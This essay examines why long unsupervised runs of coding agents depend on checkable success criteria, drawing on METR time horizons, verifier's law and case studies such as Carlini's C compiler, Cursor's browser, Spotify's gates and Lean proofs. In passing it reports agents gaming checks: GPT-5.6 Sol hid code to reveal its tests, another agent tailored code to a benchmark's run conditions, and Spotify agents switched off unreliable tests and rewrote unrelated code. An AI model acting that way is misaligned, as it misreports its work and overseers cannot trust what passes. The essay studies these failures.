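# Why long unsupervised runs of coding agents depend on checkable success criteria

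## Long unsupervised runs and the claim that checks limit them

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, with tools to read files, edit them and execute commands on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent keeps using these tools until it stops or the person stops it.

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory, instructions and stopping rule, turns some of the model's text into actions, and feeds the results back. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* that the ability to keep working for days comes more from the harness than from the model.

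People now give agents work that would take a person days, and often leave them to do it unsupervised. In an unsupervised run, no person looks at the results before the agent builds on them. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) expects people to grow comfortable with such delegation as long as they have a clear way to verify that the agent has reached its goal. If Osmani is right, longer runs need a way to check the work as well as a better model.

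### One cycle of the loop

In one of his own instructions, Osmani tells the agent to rework how a dashboard page fetches its data until Lighthouse, a Google tool that grades web pages, gives a performance score of at least 92 and the page's largest element appears in under 1.8 seconds. The agent may not change the interfaces that other code relies on. It must stop after two turns in a row without improvement, or after ten turns in total.

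The harness first places this goal in the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time. The model requests the file, and the harness returns its contents. The model then writes an edit and calls Lighthouse through the harness, which returns a score as text, say 84. Based on the score, the model keeps the edit and looks for the next delay, undoes the edit, or stops. Unless the model stops, the cycle repeats with the 84 in its context.

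This loop needs a check at two points. A check is any procedure that determines whether a result meets the success criterion, the statement of what must be true for the task to count as done. During the run, a check helps the agent choose its next step. Without the measurement of 84, the agent could not know whether its edit had made the page faster, and it would have to guess what to change next. At the end, a check determines whether the work is finished. In Claude Code, a separate evaluator model checks whether the user's condition holds each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if it does not.

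Osmani explains that the evaluator reads the session transcript to check whether the stated rules hold, not whether the work is any good. If the agent reached 92 by removing a chart that the instruction never mentioned, the evaluator would accept the page. That would be a silent miss, meaning wrong work that the agent reports as complete and that nothing flags.

### Kinds of check

The most mechanical checks are the compiler and the type checker. A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker rejects operations on the wrong sort of data, such as multiplying a name by a date. Neither requires information about what the program is for.

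Tests capture a little of that purpose. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer fixed beforehand, so a suite of tests covers only the cases its author thought of. When the task is to rewrite an existing program, the old program's output can replace those prepared answers. Both programs receive the same inputs, and any difference in output counts as a fault. The research organisation Epoch AI built a benchmark called MirrorCode from such rewrites. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, quotes Epoch AI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own.

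A numerical score, like the one from Lighthouse, has an advantage over a pass or fail because it shows how far a result falls short and whether the last change helped. Someone still has to choose what to measure and what score is high enough.

When nobody can express the criterion in code, a person can write a rubric, a list of requirements in plain language, and have a second model grade the result against it. The second model can make mistakes, but Osmani still recommends a separate checking agent because the agent that did the work can judge it successful on one aspect of a problem and overlook another. In his example, the agent judges a page fast enough on a desktop computer, but the developer cares about phones.

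Human judgement is the slowest check and the only one with direct access to what the person who set the task wants, including what they never wrote down. Osmani once asked an agent to study competing projects and draft changes that would close the gaps. He almost published the changes after reading the agent's research, but when he looked at the code, he found that it would add a lot of complexity for users with little gain. The changes could have passed every test in the project and still been a mistake.

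Every practical check measures a proxy for what the user intends, and mechanical checks that are easy to run tend to match that intent least closely. Some goals have no agreed measure at all, such as "keep going until this UI design is good", which Osmani uses as his example of a poor fit for an unattended loop.

Who controls the check also matters. An external check is one that the agent did not write and cannot change. In a self-check, the agent writes its own tests or reviews its own code. If it has misunderstood the task, its tests may well contain the same misunderstanding.

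### How long agents work unattended

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that agents work independently for "minutes or hours". Some much larger figures add up the hours of many agents working in parallel, so they don't show how long any one agent ran without a person checking it. In June 2026, users at the 99th percentile inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. By October, the company's researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays per person per day, or about 46 hours at eight hours per workday, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

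Individual projects do last longer. Nijkamp and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, had an agent spend ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result. A person checked in once a day, so the agent worked unsupervised for about a day at a time. It also referred 25 matters to that person.

People still often intervene in hard tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined tasks inside the company that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful ones involved at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports, however, that the share of such tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. The researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so part of the rise may come from people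 learning which tasks to hand over.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure in this area is the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

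p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where p is the agent's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the odds are even.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 40-hour horizon may never have worked on a task for 40 hours.

A 50% success rate is also a low bar for work that nobody will review. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI pointed out that the horizon of the best model at the time fell from an hour to about 15 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 1 in the formula. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% gave a horizon of less than a minute. If β were still 1 for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 24 minutes. Nobody has measured that figure,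 and METR considers its tasks too few to support one, but by this arithmetic the horizon depends heavily on the success rate a user needs.

In early 2025 the leading models had time horizons of around 50 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of long tasks. When it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it reported that 31 took eight hours or more and that it had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026). By May it was marking any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

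METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. The latest time horizon is about one work week. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models finish tasks of that length, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

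The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons deserves more trust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

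METR's choice of tasks matters most for the claim about checks. The tasks in its established suite have "clear success criteria that can be automatically evaluated", so the horizon describes how agents do on work where a check exists. Scoring can fail even on these tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes gamed the check by satisfying it without doing the task. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

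Results are weaker when scoring isn't automatic. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success and put those extrapolated from benchmarks at 33 times those shown by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those shown by Google's. Naam blames part of the gap on mechanical scoring, which steers benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks.

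These gaps are consistent with the claim that checks limit agents, but they do not establish it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and developers adjust it towards those that score well, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because software can score the answers in those fields. A model may do badly at judgement-heavy work because it had less useful training for it, in which case it would still do badly even if a perfect reviewer checked its work.

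### The argument in five steps

The case that checks limit agent use runs as follows, with the main objection to each step.

1. Undetected mistakes build up over a run. An agent that misreads a data format in its first hour writes everything afterwards on top of the error. *Objection:* later steps often expose earlier mistakes, and the agent then repairs them.

2. Agents cannot reliably detect their own mistakes. *Objection:* a fresh session of a capable model, with no memory of doing the work, can find serious faults. Thirty such reviews in the Salesforce campaign produced seven critical findings.

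3. Long runs therefore need external checks. *Objection:* a good enough model might make so few mistakes that it could work for days without one.

4. External checks exist for only part of knowledge work, and even there they capture only part of intent. *Objection:* people build checks, and can build more of them wherever the work is worth delegating.

5. Checking therefore limits the use of agents, as well as model ability. *Objection:* something else may run out first. Epoch AI's essay explains the survival of hand-written email largely by missing context, since a model does not know the sender's schedule, past conversations or preferences.

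## What makes a task checkable

Real tasks vary more than the five-step argument suggests, since it considers only whether a task has an external check. Some checks take a second, some take a month, and some need a person. In 2025 two AI researchers published lists of what makes a task verifiable. Both lists describe what helps developers train a model, but a long run needs something slightly different.

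### Verifier's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He called this verifier's law, and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He named five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
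2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, where a model's attempts are scored and the scores are used to adjust the model. Fast checks allow more adjustments, and accurate checks make each adjustment more useful. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly generates candidate solutions and builds on those that score well. One problem it has been used on is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed arrangement almost at once, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better.

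"Law" is a strong word here. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But as Wei notes, benchmarks without those properties are less likely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Easy checking doesn't guarantee progress either. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, but a wrong guess gives almost no hint about where to look next. Such cases need not contradict the law, since it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", but that condition also makes the law hard to refute.

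In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gave a shorter list, based on whether an AI can practise the task. The environment must be resettable, so the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automated process can score each one. The last two conditions largely repeat Wei's properties, but resetting is separate. An agent cannot unsend an email to a customer, for example. Code is easier to reset. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that version control, the software that records each change to a codebase, shows exactly what an agent altered and often lets people reverse it.

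### Four meanings of "checkable"

People use "checkable" or "verifiable" for at least four properties, and a task can have some of them without the others.

A task can be clearly specified, with a success criterion that nobody could dispute, and still be hard to check. In Wei's example, researchers could define exactly the health benefit they expect from a diet of only bison and broccoli, but they would still need years to find out whether it occurs. Other tasks are easy to check but hard to specify. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, but anyone can check whether the label is right. Karpathy uses this contrast to explain why AI has reached work that ordinary programs could not. Programmers had to specify a task in order to automate it, whereas training can automate tasks whose results people can verify.

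A check can also be quick without being automatic. Wei says that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works properly, which is optimistic because a layperson would notice missing photos but not leaked passwords. Even a quick look also requires a person. Other checks are automatic but expensive. A company can automate the whole process of testing whether new data improves its language model and still spend a lot of money training the model twice.

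Finally, a check can be clear and run automatically with little compute, yet still not match what the user wants. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves this for a formal model of mathematics in which a system can ask a perfect verifier whether any statement is true. The verifier's answers don't show which true statements are worth having, so the system could produce endless correct trivia. Software has the same problem. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models calls for verifiers that are scalable, robust and faithful to the user's intent.

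An unsupervised run needs a check that is automatic, practical to use repeatedly, and close enough to the task's intent that passing it is evidence that the agent did what was intended. A clear specification helps people build such a check but cannot replace it.

### Checks in training and checks during a run

Developers can prepare checks for training that users usually can't prepare for a real task. For a competition mathematics problem, the developer has an answer key, and a program compares the model's final answer with it in milliseconds. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key privileged information because a user with a new problem doesn't have it. Without the key, checking an answer can be almost as hard as solving the problem.

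The Qwen team builds training tasks from changes that programmers have already made to public projects. Its software separates each change into the fix and the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its earlier state. It then confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. A user who asks an agent for a new feature can't confirm that the tests pass on a correct version, because no correct version exists yet.

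Long runs need a check that works during the run. Checks used in training help indirectly, by producing a model that makes fewer mistakes, but they do not show which steps of a given run are wrong. *Rethinking Verifiability* notes that training can also teach models to look for errors as they work, because they earn more reward if they notice a wrong line of reasoning and abandon it. This is a self-check, though, and nobody has compared its result with an answer key for the current task.

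Training and real runs also call for different speeds. A ten-minute check is slow for training, where a million attempts would take 19 years to check unless many checks ran in parallel. In a real run, an agent could use the same check 50 times in a little over eight hours. A long run therefore doesn't need all of Wei's properties to the same degree. It can tolerate a slower check, but not one so noisy that the agent keeps bad changes and discards good ones.

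Some problems can be checked at run time and need no training set. In the hexagon problem, for example, AlphaEvolve has only one problem to solve and can measure every attempt. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that more often the task as a whole has only a weak check, but some parts have strong ones. An agent building a tax program can test the program's arithmetic thoroughly, even if only an accountant can judge the tax advice the program gives.

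### Whether checking is easier than doing

Much of the optimism about delegation depends on the belief that checking work is easier than doing it. This is true of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can take many attempts but checking a finished grid only means looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes. There is also some evidence from AI. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and compared their judgments with human marks. Each model judged steps correctly more often than it had produced correct steps. That is a low bar, because a model that called every step correct would be right about all the correct steps, so its score as a checker would equal its score as a solver.

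Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again. An essay can be much harder to check than to write. An agent can write a report with 200 factual claims in minutes, but a person who spends three minutes on each claim needs ten hours to check it. Scientific hypotheses, such as the one about the bison diet, are even harder to check because the checker has to wait for events in the world. The Qwen team argues that reliable verification has become the harder problem in coding too, now that agents easily produce complex solutions.

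The LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the belief that checking is easier than solving to NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check. Even if checking is easier than solving within NP, that is little evidence about problems outside it. The post's counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

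One commenter replied that a person who delegates work doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If it isn't obvious that a program halts, the person can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The commenter added that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

The response was that these cases look easy because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. Sending work back also fails when the reviewer is confident and wrong, which is more likely if the author is trying to fool them.

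This dispute rests on the difference between two claims about a program, that it has a bug and that it has none. A single failing input proves the first, but proving the second requires covering every input. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and testing a billion pairs per second would take about 10^22 years. The optimistic commenter relied on bug claims being easy to confirm. If an AI reviewer describes a security hole, someone can prove it right by carrying out the attack. Another participant objected that finding and fixing one problem after another never establishes that none remain. Both are right about unsupervised runs, since bug reports help the agent during the work but don't show when the work is finished.

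Rice's theorem, which the Qwen team cites, limits this kind of checking. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior when run has a given property, such as never crashing or giving the same results as a particular older program, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. As another participant in the exchange noted, there is no general method for deciding whether a program computes a given function, but a computer can easily check whether a proof that it does is valid. A harness can therefore, in effect, automate the advice to send unclear work back by requiring the agent to submit a proof with its program and rejecting anything that arrives without one.

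In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth guessed that he and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, have different expectations about AI mostly because they disagree about whether checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Other forum members disputed his account of Christiano's view. For coding agents, the answer varies by task. Checking is easier when a solution comes with evidence that a short procedure can examine, and harder when the checker must rule out every possible fault or wait for real-world results.

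### Three requests

The table applies the conditions to three requests a user might give an agent: port a library with a full test suite to another programming language, make a function twice as fast, and make the sign-up page better.

| Condition | Port the library | Double the function's speed | Improve the sign-up page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed criterion | Yes, the tests | Yes, for a fixed machine and set of inputs | No |
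| Time per check | Seconds to minutes | Minutes, with repeated timing | Days to months |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes, on separate machines | Only with enough visitors |
| Noise | Very low | Moderate | High |
| Graded score | Share of tests passed | Running time | Sign-up rate, if the user chooses it |
| Fresh start | Yes | Yes | Only with new visitors |
| Automatic scoring | Yes | Yes | Only after someone sets up a live test |
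| Match with intent | Close | Depends on the inputs | Unknown until someone defines "better" |

Simon Willison, a software developer, had a coding agent port an HTML library from Python to JavaScript, a task that meets nearly every condition for being checkable. He described the work in December 2025 in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*. The library reads HTML, the code behind web pages, and must handle invalid pages exactly as the HTML5 standard prescribes. An independent project had already written thousands of tests for this. Willison read the agent's plan before it started, then gave it eight prompts over about four hours, part of which he spent buying a Christmas tree. The result passed 9,200 tests, but these covered only part of what a user might want from the library. Afterwards, Willison still wondered how much better the library would have been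 if an expert team had written it by hand.

The speed request needs two checks, because the new function must run in half the time and still return the same results. Timing depends on the machine and the inputs. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *PERFOPT-Bench* that a change can speed up a program on one type of processor and slow it down on another. In one of their tests, an agent studied how the benchmark ran the program and adapted the code to those conditions, so the gain didn't carry over to general use. Whether that counts as cheating depends on intent. If a company always runs the function on the same kind of data, adapting it to that data is good engineering.

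When an agent rewrites a function to make it faster, the old function can serve as the specification for the new one's results. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had agents write faster functions together with proofs that the old and new versions agree on every input. A program called Lean checked the proofs. The agents succeeded on 156 of 189 functions, but the median speedup was only about 12%, so a perfect check on correctness doesn't guarantee a large speedup. In a second experiment on whole applications, the functions that agents rewrote ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications containing them ran only 1.12 times as fast, so the speed of one function was a poor proxy for the speed of the application.

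People also don't always run the checks they have. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) examined proposed changes meant to speed up open-source software and found few numerical measurements, whether a person or an agent had written the change.

The sign-up page has no success criterion until someone chooses one, usually the share of visitors who sign up. An A/B test measures this by showing each visitor one of two versions of the page at random. Suppose 10% sign up now and a new design would raise that to 11%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 15,000 visitors per version. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need a month to run the test, while the agent could produce a new design every few minutes.

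Companies with far more traffic also wait for experiment results. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) describes two experiments on Netflix's sign-up page, one with about 30,000 visitors over two weeks and another with about 125,000 over two months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) gives three days to three months as the typical length of experiments in industry.

Skipping the wait for results would be risky, because plausible improvements often fail. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) cites a finding that 70% of promising ideas did not improve the measure they targeted, rising to 80–90% in well-optimised systems. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) collected 318 website A/B tests that each ran for more than three weeks. In 113 of them, the new version did worse than the original page, with the whole 95% confidence interval for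 its effect below zero. An agent that kept redesigning a page without waiting for results would often build on a change that had made it worse.

AI can produce good ideas for sign-up pages, but confirming them can take a live test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes an AI system that predicted much higher sign-up rates for centred forms with a soft shadow. A large consumer brand confirmed this by testing the design on half of its traffic, where it got 15,100 sign-ups, against 3,400 from the old design.

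### How preparation changes a task

Wei points out that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Suppose a user wants a calendar app to understand phrases such as "the first Monday after Easter". At first, a person has to judge every result. If that person writes down fifty phrases with the correct dates, the agent can check its work against them as often as needed. The list is an external check as long as the agent can't edit it.

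Making a task checkable takes effort. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) observes that users with tests must check whether the tests capture their intent, as well as checking the code. Users could ask a model to write the tests, but models have been much worse at this than at judging a given answer. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues studied mostly small open models that wrote each test suite in one go. The suites accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, because the models added requirements that weren't in the task description. Letting models reason first closed most of the gap between judging and test-writing for a version of Claude Opus, but did not help GPT-5.1.

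Chen and colleagues found that models chose good inputs for their tests but often worked out the wrong expected answers. The most effective repair they found was to run a correct program on those inputs and use its output as the expected answers. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable test suites, which still caught 94% of wrong programs. The result helps explain why ports suit agents so well, since the old program can supply the expected answers from the start, while for a new feature someone has to work them out.

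The speed request needs less preparation. The user can keep the old function for comparison, choose inputs that resemble real use, hide some of them from the agent, and time every run on the same machine. The agent can then work unattended, much as it would on a port.

Preparation can make only part of the sign-up page task checkable in the same way. The user can write automatic tests that the form works on a phone, that the page loads within two seconds and that no required field has disappeared. An agent can work against those tests for hours, but passing them doesn't show that more people will sign up. *Squoosh Bench* evaluates a model called UX-1 on predicting the results of past A/B tests, and an accurate predictor could replace weeks of waiting with seconds. The agent would then be optimizing for the model's predictions, including its mistakes, so the site would still need occasional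 live tests. Its owner would also have to decide whether "better" means more sign-ups this month or more customers who are still there a year later.

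## Long runs that had a check to work against

### A C compiler and its tests

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler for the C programming language that would be good enough to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Few software projects have better checks. Developers have collected tests for C compilers for decades, and they can compile almost any other C program with GCC, an established compiler, to see how it should behave.

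Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a simple harness. Each agent had its own copy of the project. It claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. The harness then started a fresh session. No agent managed the others. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

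The agents could easily divide the work while the check consisted of many small tests, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Work on the Linux kernel was harder to divide because the kernel is one huge program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini changed the check so that the agents could make progress again. The new version compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug.

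This is good evidence that the check limits what a long run can achieve, because only the check changed while the model, the number of agents and the goal stayed the same. But the model mattered too. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but its compiler couldn't compile any large real-world project, while the one Opus 4.6 produced could.

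No human reviewed the agents' work, and Carlini didn't direct it, but he put most of his effort into their tests and working environment. As the agents worked, he watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up stricter automatic testing of each change.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini notes that on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, it relies on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. He also notes that the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off.

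Outside testing found more serious bugs. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, found in early results that the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. The mistranslated programs compiled without any warning but gave wrong answers.

Regehr ran the second tool himself, shrank the failing programs to a few lines each, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the bugs. He gave it no guidance except those short programs and two reference compilers. Most of the bugs involved conversions between integer types. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool turned up no more errors, so the true failure rate on such programs is probably below 1 in 67,000. Regehr still expects more bugs in the parts of C that the tools don't cover.

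Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, was more pessimistic in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He read the code and concluded that several design choices served to pass tests, so the compiler would not generalize well beyond them. Regehr's result, published two weeks later, suggests that the problem was less serious than Lattner thought, since 11 fixes were enough for the compiler to handle a wide range of new programs.

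Lattner also thinks that Claude learned the code of GCC and LLVM, the project Clang belongs to, during training and effectively translated large parts of it. Some of the success may therefore come from the existing compilers in its training data, and a project with equally good tests but no similar programs to learn from could go worse.

### Cursor's browser and Spotify's gates

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a similar project with far more agents and a much looser check. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, according to Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026).

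The agents could check their work against the official web standards, which were included in the project, and compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. They also wrote in Rust, whose compiler catches many errors. But they didn't have to pass any of these checks before saving a change.

Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when the team required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin decided to allow small errors and rely on other agents to fix them. The system then peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour, with an error rate that Lin calls small and constant.

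Two days after the announcement, however, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. None of the latest 100 versions compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*).

Both accounts can be true. If a thousand changes arrive every hour and a few break something, agents may repair each break quickly without the whole program ever compiling. Lin later wrote that such a system needs a final clean-up before release. Cursor had announced the browser without pointing to a version known to work.

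A week after the criticism, Lin showed Willison a version that could display GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents were still building support for it.

The only way to control the agents during a run was to stop them. Between runs, people rewrote the instructions. Lin blames the original specification for an early design that could not grow into a full browser. The agents were also supposed to build everything from scratch but imported existing libraries, so the instructions for a later run listed the ones to avoid. The Rust compiler could not have caught these imports, since code that uses a forbidden library still compiles.

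Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) puts the experiment's cost at several million dollars and ranks the resulting code among the 5% hardest to maintain. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, found it impressive that the browser worked at all, but said that two open-source browser projects did much more with much less code.

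The critic embedding-shapes then built a simpler browser in three days by directing a single Codex agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a browser that displays web pages with 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's project. The smaller project had a more modest goal, but it also had a person who could tell the agent when something was wrong.

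Two of Cursor's other long runs had clearer targets, because an existing program showed most of what the new code had to do. One run spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another. The result passed the company's automated builds and tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review. The other run made video rendering 25 times as fast, and Cursor accepted the code into its product.

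Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that make changes across thousands of software components without direct supervision. An agent can propose a change to the engineers only after the change passes the harness's automatic formatting, build and test checks. The agent can run the same checks while it works, but it doesn't see how they operate.

If a change passes, a second model, the judge, compares it with the original instructions. Spotify added the judge because some agents did more than they were asked, such as rewriting unrelated code or switching off unreliable tests. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects itself in half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so some rejections may be mistakes.

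A strict gate suits Spotify partly because its changes are independent, so a failed change to one component doesn't delay the others, whereas Cursor's agents all worked on the same program. The gate can still let bad changes through. Spotify worries most about changes that pass every test but do the wrong thing, because engineers struggle to spot them among thousands of others.

### Proofs that a computer checked

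Mathematicians can use a stricter check, Lean, the proof checker that Ye and colleagues used for their faster functions. People or models write a proof in Lean's programming language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted.

The best-documented long run with Lean was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning that some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the run used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars".

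According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, people chose the problems and launched the agents, which reached a solution after about 88 hours. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The agents therefore worked for more than three and a half days before Lean checked the complete proof. They may have tested smaller pieces along the way, but the run counts against the claim that long runs need external checks, if that means a check at every stage. With thousands of agents, many attempts can fail as long as one succeeds and the final check can confirm it.

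Researchers outside OpenAI also used Lean to decide when results were ready to publish. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, published three results with Lean-checked proofs on the same day. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that he held back another because Lean had not finished checking it.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science since 1999. It concerns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in which someone must decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis said that there is some constant c > 0 such that every method of solving puzzles with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026),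 OpenAI's method needs only about

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where the O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough puzzles the new method beats 2^(cn) however small c is.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100 variables, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could have confirmed the result by timing the method on real puzzles. It required a proof, so a proof checker is much more useful than tests for this task.

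Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement is the one its readers care about. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed version. So Lean checked the logic externally, but only the AI itself checked that the two versions matched. This is less of a problem for a famous hypothesis, because many experts know exactly what the statement should say. Two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs within days.

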